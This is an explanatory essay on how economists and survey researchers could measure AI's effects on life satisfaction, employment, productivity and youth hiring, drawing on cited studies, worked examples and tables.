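Easterlin's explanation is that people judge their lives against a standard that rises with income. They get used to what they have and compare themselves with others who are getting richer too. If everyone's pay doubles, nobody is richer relative to their neighbours. On this view, growth really has done little to make people more satisfied.

Growth may also bring harms that cancel its benefits, such as pollution or weaker ties between people. O'Connor cites research finding that happiness is more likely to rise with growth when inequality is stable or falling and people keep trusting each other. Average happiness can keep changing for decades, and it has risen in most of the countries he studied. Easterlin attributed rising happiness more to full employment and welfare policies than to growth.

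Prati and Senik explore another possibility, that people really have become more satisfied but also stricter in how they use the scale. The top of the ladder is the best life a person can imagine for herself, which may improve as the world does.

Suppose a woman rates her life 7 out of 10 today. Over the next twenty years, AI brings better medicine and more free time, and her satisfaction rises to 9.1 on today's scale. But she can now imagine a life that would score 13 on that scale, and she calls that life a 10. Her 9.1 is 70% of 13, so she rates her life 7 again. The survey shows no change even though her satisfaction has risen by 30%.

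Researchers might detect this by also asking her how satisfied she was twenty years ago. If she remembers correctly but uses her new scale, she will say 5.4 instead of the 7 she gave at the time, because 7 is 54% of 13. Dividing 7 by 5.4 gives the factor by which her scale has stretched, 1.3, and multiplying her current answer by 1.3 recovers the 9.1.

Prati and Senik did this for the United States, where surveys had asked people which step they had stood on five years earlier. In 1964, for example, people put their 1959 position at 5.92 on average, although the average answer in 1959 had been 6.58. If only the top of the scale moved, Americans were about two and a half times as satisfied in 2008 as in 1959. If the whole scale moved up, their satisfaction roughly doubled.

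These numbers depend on people's memories. To measure the error, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their satisfaction with their lives, then asked them two weeks later to recall how satisfied they had been. People remembered being 0.12 points less satisfied than they had said. Prati and Senik therefore subtracted 0.12 points from every five-year comparison. They defend this with a test in which people's errors in recalling their income were similar after one year and after two. But five years is much longer, and income is easier to remember than satisfaction. In the version where the whole scale moves, correcting for that movement adds about 0.6 points every five years. A memory bias of about 0.7 points, instead of 0.12, would cancel that correction.

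Easterlin can also explain the woman's answers without any change in the scale. Perhaps she remembers how she lived but not how she felt, finds that life poor by her new standards, and concludes that she can't have been very satisfied. In that case her satisfaction was 7 then and is 7 now. Prati and Senik accept that their data fit both explanations, and think the truth is probably somewhere in between.

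The best evidence that people change how they use the scale comes from disasters. Ukrainians gave the same average answer in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. People in France reported one of their happiest years on record in 2020, although the country spent part of it in lockdown. After correcting for this change in how people use the scale, satisfaction fell in both cases, in Ukraine by about two steps. It is hard to believe that the war left Ukrainians as satisfied as before, though people may adapt even to war. Unchanged average answers could therefore hide harm from AI as well as benefits.

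The online forum post *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* prompted discussion of a way to test whether people's use of happiness scales has changed. Unhappy people are more likely to leave their jobs or partners. If a low score now reflects a better life than it used to, the link between low scores and leaving should have weakened, but it seems to have stayed about the same. This is evidence against such a change, but it is hard to interpret because leaving may also have become easier.

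### Can relabelling the scale reverse the answer?

A score of 8 is better than a 7, but the step from 7 to 8 may not be worth the same as the step from 2 to 3. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this makes it nearly impossible to say which of two groups is happier on average. An invented example shows the problem:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Everyone says 6 | Half say 4, half say 7 |
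| Average if all steps are equal | 6 | 5.5 |
| Average if going from 6 to 7 is worth three ordinary steps | 6 | 6.5 |

People are worse off by one calculation and better off by the other. Both calculations keep the answers in the same order, so we can't tell from the survey which is right.

Many researchers assume that happiness follows a bell curve and estimate its average from the answers. But this doesn't solve the problem. If happiness has mean μ and variance σ², replacing every value x with eˣ keeps everyone in the same order and gives an average of

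e^(μ + σ²/2)

The σ² term raises the average more for the group whose members differ more from one another, so that group can overtake one that was ahead. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and found that none met the conditions for a ranking that would hold under every relabelling. Whether they find an Easterlin paradox also depends on which curve they assume. AI could easily cause this problem, because it may widen the differences between people by helping some a lot while hurting others.

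One reply is that people seem to treat the steps on a scale as equal. In an experiment that Prati and Senik describe, researchers asked people which ages they would call young, somewhat young, middle-aged and so on. The participants divided adult life into equal blocks of about 15 years, although nobody had told them to. If people use satisfaction scales in the same way, it is possible but far-fetched that the step from 6 to 7 is as big as three other steps combined.

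Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald replied differently in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022). They found that people's chance of later leaving their jobs, partners or homes rose by roughly the same amount with each step down in the scores they gave them. This shows that the numbers contain real information, and suggests that the steps are about equal, unless the relation between feelings and leaving is curved in just the way that hides unequal steps.

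These replies make extreme relabelling implausible, but they don't rule out milder versions. Researchers can guard against those by publishing how many people gave each answer as well as the average. If AI raised the share of people at or above every step, relabelling the steps could not turn the gain into a loss. Even then, two people who both say 7 may not be equally happy. Bond told Purdue University (2019) that people within a category may differ in ways these studies can't measure.

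### Letting people choose the weights

Satisfaction may not be all that people care about. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues asked people to choose between hypothetical options, such as a well-paid job that leaves less time for sleep and a lower-paid one that leaves more, and to say which would make them happier. According to Prati and Senik, people chose the option they thought would make them happier only about 80% of the time.

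In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and a slightly different group of colleagues proposed asking about many aspects of life and letting people's choices decide how much each one counts. They showed about 4,600 Americans pairs of options that differed in several aspects. One option might offer slightly better health and slightly less freedom, for example. From the choices they estimated a weight, wᵢ, for each aspect, which gives

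change in well-being = Σ wᵢ × change in rating of aspect i

Suppose that after AI arrives, a woman rates her health 0.5 points higher, her time with family 0.2 higher and her sense of purpose 0.4 lower. If her choices imply weights of 1, 1.2 and 0.8, her well-being has risen by 0.5 + 0.24 − 0.32 = 0.42. Happiness and life satisfaction got high weights in the study, but so did family, health, security, values and freedom.

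This approach suits AI well because it could show that people are healthier but feel less useful, and how much each change matters to them. It also doesn't require experts to set the weights. But the aspects overlap, so researchers may count the same gain twice. People may also choose differently when the options are real. And ratings of health or freedom, like ratings of life, can drift as people's standards change.

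### What losing a job does

If AI puts many people out of work, surveys of well-being could reveal harm that income figures miss. Prati and Senik used a panel of West Germans from the 1980s, which followed the same people from year to year. They estimated that becoming unemployed lowered life satisfaction by 0.84 points out of 10, even after controlling for changes in household income, while doubling household income raised it by only 0.17 points. The 0.17 estimate is probably too low, because people respond less to a good year than to a lasting rise, but the gap is still very large.

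Unhappy people may also be more likely to lose their jobs. To separate cause from effect, researchers study factory closures and mass layoffs, in which people lose their jobs whatever their state of mind. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, concludes from such studies that job loss causes much of the harm. One study of closures in Denmark found that workers' death rate was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher twenty years later, despite Denmark's generous welfare state.

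Some studies find that unemployed people feel about as good from day to day as people with jobs, because they spend less time working, which many people don't enjoy, and more time on leisure. So if AI caused mass unemployment, average mood might hold steady while life satisfaction fell. Someone who thinks only feelings matter would be much less worried by this than someone who trusts people's overall judgment of their lives.

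The harm also depends on why people aren't working. More than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, but the 20–30% of retirees who feel forced into retirement do much worse than those who choose it. When unemployed people reach retirement age, their well-being can improve even though their income and daily routine stay the same, apparently because they can now say they are retired. If AI replaced only some workers, they would still feel the stigma of being unemployed, but that stigma might fade if hardly anyone had a job.

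Money alone may not make up for losing work. In American and Swedish studies, 85–89% of lottery winners kept working, though many took more time off. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that people would need other sources of structure and purpose as well as a basic income. Older people seem to benefit from as little as an hour of volunteering a week, but people who volunteer may already be healthier and more sociable.

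### Are workers who use AI more satisfied?

The most careful evidence on workers comes from Germany, where Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella compared people in occupations more and less exposed to AI between 2000 and 2020. In a 2023 working paper, they reported that exposed workers had become less satisfied with their lives. In the version published in 2025, *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, they found no significant harm on average and some improvement in physical health. When they instead used workers' own reports of their exposure, they found small falls in life and job satisfaction. The results evidently depend on how researchers measure exposure, and the data end before ChatGPT was released.

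Studies from 2026 are just as mixed:

- In Australia, *The Impact of AI Exposure on Labor Market Outcomes and Worker Well-Being* (2026) used data from 2002 to 2022. Workers exposed to AI worked fewer hours, earned more per hour and felt more autonomy, but were less satisfied with their job security.
- In Finland, Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, found no systematic link between using AI and job satisfaction in 2023, although AI users were more engaged in their work. Fear of being replaced by technology had not risen since 2018. But only 9% of workers used AI themselves, so the survey could easily have missed an effect.
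- In 27 European countries, *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* found slightly lower life satisfaction among employees who were more exposed to AI.
- In the United States, Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, found that workers who used AI for more tasks were more satisfied with their lives but also lonelier.

The European and American results may differ because they measure different things. The European study's measure of exposure includes software that assigns people's work and tracks what they do, while the American survey asked whether people used AI for tasks such as writing or finding information. People may well like using AI more than being managed by it.

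The American survey covered 6,238 workers in March 2026. Those who used AI averaged 7.1 for life satisfaction, and those who didn't averaged 6.7. But 42% of the users lived in households earning at least $150,000 a year, compared with 17% of the others. Users were still more satisfied after Bather and colleagues adjusted for income, education and occupation, but confident or ambitious people may be both more satisfied and quicker to try AI. AI use was also linked to loneliness, though this became clear only after the adjustments for income and education. That fits the trial in which people who gave up AI assistants became less lonely, but the survey can't show that AI caused the loneliness.

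### How big would an AI effect have to be?

Individual answers to the ladder question have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If researchers survey n people before a change and n other people afterwards, the smallest change they are likely to detect is about

2.8 × 2 × √(2/n)

The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The last column of the table shows how many adults would have to lose their jobs to lower the average by a detectable amount, based on the German estimate that losing a job lowers a person's score by 0.84 points.

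| People in each survey | Smallest change likely to be detected | Share of adults losing their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 points | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.08 points | 9% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 points | 3% |

A typical national poll of 1,000 people could therefore miss a rise in unemployment as large as the one during the Great Depression. Real surveys are often less precise than the table suggests, because researchers give some answers extra weight to make the sample match the population. With the margin of error Bather and colleagues report, two surveys like theirs would be likely to detect a change only if it were roughly 0.4 points or more.

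The average can change for reasons unrelated to AI, and larger samples don't solve this problem. The American ladder average fell by 0.26 points between 2001 and 2002 and rose by 0.33 between 2006 and 2007. Changes in the wording, the order of questions or the company running the survey can also move the average, so statistical agencies should keep the questions the same from now on. Prati and Senik recommend adding a question about life a year ago and, at least once, a question about life two weeks ago, to help separate changes in how people use the scale from bad memory.

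Even a perfectly measured average can hide large losses for some people. Suppose AI puts 5% of adults out of work and raises everyone else's income by 20%. By the German estimates, the job losses lower average satisfaction by 0.04 points and the higher incomes raise it by 0.04, so the average stays the same even though the 5% who lost their jobs are much less satisfied with life.

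## How could AI's part in the change be separated from everything else?

Suppose average life satisfaction in a country fell by half a point between 2024 and 2030. AI might have caused the fall, but so might a recession, a war or an ageing population. Even a perfect measure of welfare would not show how much each contributed. To find AI's part in the change, economists have to estimate what would have happened without AI, which they call the counterfactual.

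The usual way is to find similar people who didn't get AI and assume that, without it, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Then

effect of AI = change for people with AI − change for people without it

If pay rises by 8% at firms that use AI and by 5% at similar firms that don't, the estimated effect of AI on pay is 3 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

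Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is hard when the technology reaches everyone, because nobody is unaffected. People who never open a chatbot still buy from firms that use AI and compete for jobs with people who use it. These indirect effects, called spillovers, can make the comparison understate or overstate AI's benefit. If AI helps scientists discover a vaccine, users and non-users both live longer, so comparing them shows no effect. If a designer who uses AI takes customers from one who doesn't, the measured gain is too large because it includes the second designer's loss.

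ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while central banks were raising interest rates sharply and companies were still adjusting after the pandemic.

### How researchers build a comparison

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI, or which tasks they can use it for, so the groups being compared should otherwise be alike. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far more capable, so the 19% is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people whether AI helps them.

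Such a trial can show what AI does for a particular person doing a particular task while the rest of the economy stays the same, but not what happens to wages or prices when everybody has AI. Researchers could get closer by giving AI to everyone in randomly chosen towns and comparing those towns with others. This would include effects on neighbours and local employers, but not effects that reach the whole country, such as those of a new vaccine. Trials are also getting harder to run. When METR tried a follow-up with newer tools, some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

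Where nobody has run a trial, researchers can compare places that AI reaches at different times. The study that found a 15% rise in customer-support agents' productivity could do this because the company gave agents the assistant in stages. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared whole firms, using the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. An earlier version of the study, as described by AI World, found that junior hiring at adopting firms slowed sharply from early 2023 while senior employment kept growing.

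But firms choose when to adopt AI, and may do so because they already plan to hire fewer juniors. Many firms in the comparison group, which never advertise for such a specialist, also use AI. If young people turned away by adopters find jobs at other firms, the difference between the two groups counts each of them twice, once as a job lost and once as a job gained.

A sudden ban avoids the problem that firms choose when to adopt AI. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to bypass internet blocks. In a later version of the study, with over 36,000 programmers,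 less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

The findings changed so much that both versions seem to warrant caution. Bans and outages also measure the wrong thing for judging a whole society, namely how much people struggle in the first days after losing a tool, before they find a substitute. We can learn little from a month without ChatGPT in 2023 about what decades of AI do to medicine or schools.

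Growth accounting needs no comparison group. Economists estimate how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu assumed that within ten years firms would profitably use AI for tasks worth 4.6% of the economy. Experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs on such tasks by 27%, which lowers total costs by about 14.4% because labour is only part of the total. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into much the same formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade.

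Their estimates differ tenfold only because their inputs differ. Acemoglu took his from experiments with early chatbots, and AI can now do many more tasks. The formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which may bring most of the benefit. It covers the whole economy, which no experiment can, but it forecasts AI's effect from assumptions and doesn't measure what AI did.

### Why gains shrink between the task and the result

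Growth accounting also assumes that time saved on a task turns into something useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one in the same week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many of the apparent non-users might have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

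| What they counted | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, therefore rose by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version with two equally important stages, writing and reviewing, total output is

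(½ × writing⁻³ + ½ × reviewing⁻³)^(−1/3)

If review stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This limit disappears if AI also learns to review code well, so today's small effect on releases may not last.

Releasing software doesn't benefit anyone until people use it. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

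*Who is using AI to code?*, a study of 160,000 programmers, found that AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised code contributions by only 3.6%. Almost all of that gain went to experienced programmers.

### Is AI keeping young people out of work?

The argument over young workers shows how hard it is to assign causes even with excellent data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

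The 19% figure relies on less exposed occupations to show what would have happened without AI. This method fails if AI pushes young people into those occupations. Suppose that, without AI, the more exposed and less exposed occupations would each employ 100 young people. If AI prevents ten from becoming programmers and they all take shop jobs instead, employment is 90 in the more exposed occupations and 110 in the less exposed ones. That is a gap of 18%, though nobody is out of work. Such shifts may explain part of the American gap, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

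Other explanations include higher interest rates and remote work, which, according to research reported by Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, makes companies less keen to hire young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these by comparing employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, with adjustments for each rival cause:

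| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

By this test, education explains about half of the gap and interest rates almost none. With all three adjustments, the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +3, which includes zero.

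The hardest part of the dispute is whether to adjust for education. If graduates had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment removes an error. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, we would expect it to hurt graduates in particular, and the adjustment removes part of the effect economists are looking for. They can't tell from the payroll data which is true.

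Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports its figures for people aged 15 to 29:

| Type of job | Hiring rate, 2022 | Hiring rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low exposure to AI | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Open to replacement by AI | 3.2% | 3.0% |

Difference-in-differences would suggest that AI raised youth hiring by half a percentage point, probably because other things hurt hiring in the less exposed jobs. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, mentions US tariffs and swings in immigration. Hiring in coding jobs also fell, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. However, the Canadian age group is much wider than the American one, so it could hide a fall among recent graduates.

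The Bank of Canada's findings were gloomier. Unemployed people in exposed occupations had become less likely to find work than others, though employed people in those occupations were no more likely to lose their jobs. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025. But that comparison spans the pandemic, so part of the change may have come before ChatGPT.

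Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. The American findings are similar, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see no widespread job losses and attribute the gap to reduced hiring. Both the French and American data also show fewer people leaving their jobs, which leaves fewer openings for newcomers whether or not AI is involved.

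Tests on other data give mixed results. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries and states in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. He attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy. In Norway, Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found small effects that could be due to chance. When they pretended that AI had arrived earlier, they found a larger "effect" for most age groups, which AI cannot have caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found some differences between exposed and other occupations before ChatGPT's release.

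Asking employers isn't a reliable way to isolate AI's effect on job losses, because companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway, according to the French Treasury study *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026).

AI probably explains some of the American gap. The gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to support their own work. But nobody can yet say whether AI accounts for most of the 19% or only a small part.

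### Why an early verdict may be wrong

Firms often have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year. It moves ten of them from their normal work to redesigning how the firm uses AI, so its output falls from $10 million to $9 million. The redesign is an investment, but the statistics don't count it as output, so productivity appears to fall by 10%. Two years later all 100 are back at their normal work, each producing $120,000, and output is $12 million.

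Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021, because measured productivity dips before it rises. The statistics understate productivity growth during the dip and overstate it afterwards, when part of the extra output is a return on uncounted investment. Using earlier computer hardware and software as a guide, they calculated that by the end of 2017 American productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed.

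French firms may be near the start of such a curve. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey in which 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but only 31% of those firms had seen productivity gains. The firms expect larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment. They don't expect their prices to fall much, so their customers may wait longer to benefit. These expectations may be wrong, since METR's programmers misjudged AI's effect even on work they had just finished.

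The J-curve could also become an excuse for any disappointing result. A firm that has wasted its money on AI looks just like one whose investment hasn't paid off yet. To tell them apart, economists need to know how much firms now spend on retraining and reorganisation, and check later whether those that spent more did better.

Early results can also be too favourable. Building data centres raises GDP before anyone uses them, and some harms take years to appear. If companies hire fewer beginners, they save money immediately, but ten years later there may be too few experienced people to check what AI does.

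### What to record before it is too late

Some evidence will be impossible to collect once nearly everyone uses AI, such as how much people who have never used it would pay to have it. Surveys of AI's value usually cover only its users, so researchers should also survey these people now. In five years, many of them will depend on AI and won't be able to say what it was worth to them before it changed their habits. Surveying them now would at least let researchers compare their earlier answers with their later ones.

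Time use is just as hard to reconstruct, because people can describe what they did yesterday but not how they spent a typical Tuesday in 2026. Coyle and Poquiz want more data on people's tasks and time, and they want labour surveys to include questions about the technology people use. They also want statistical agencies to record which AI services firms buy, because existing surveys usually show whether a firm uses AI but not how much. Technology companies hold much more detailed records, which they could share in anonymous form.

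Well-being surveys need to follow the same people from before they start using AI, and record when they start and what they use it for. Researchers could then compare the satisfaction, health, income and friendships of someone who began in 2027 with those of a similar person who began in 2029. People will still choose when to start, so the surveys should also record events, such as a new job or a divorce, that might explain both when someone started and any later change in these outcomes. The German research on workers exposed to AI could use data going back to 2000 only because a survey had included the same questions since long before ChatGPT.

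Governments and schools could also create comparison groups on purpose. A ministry that plans to buy AI tutors for every school will probably need a few years to install them. It could draw lots to decide which schools go first, then have all pupils take tests without using AI, once at the start and again before the last schools join. It would learn far more about the tutors' effects this way than if the keenest schools went first. The lottery would be useless once every pupil had an AI tutor at home.
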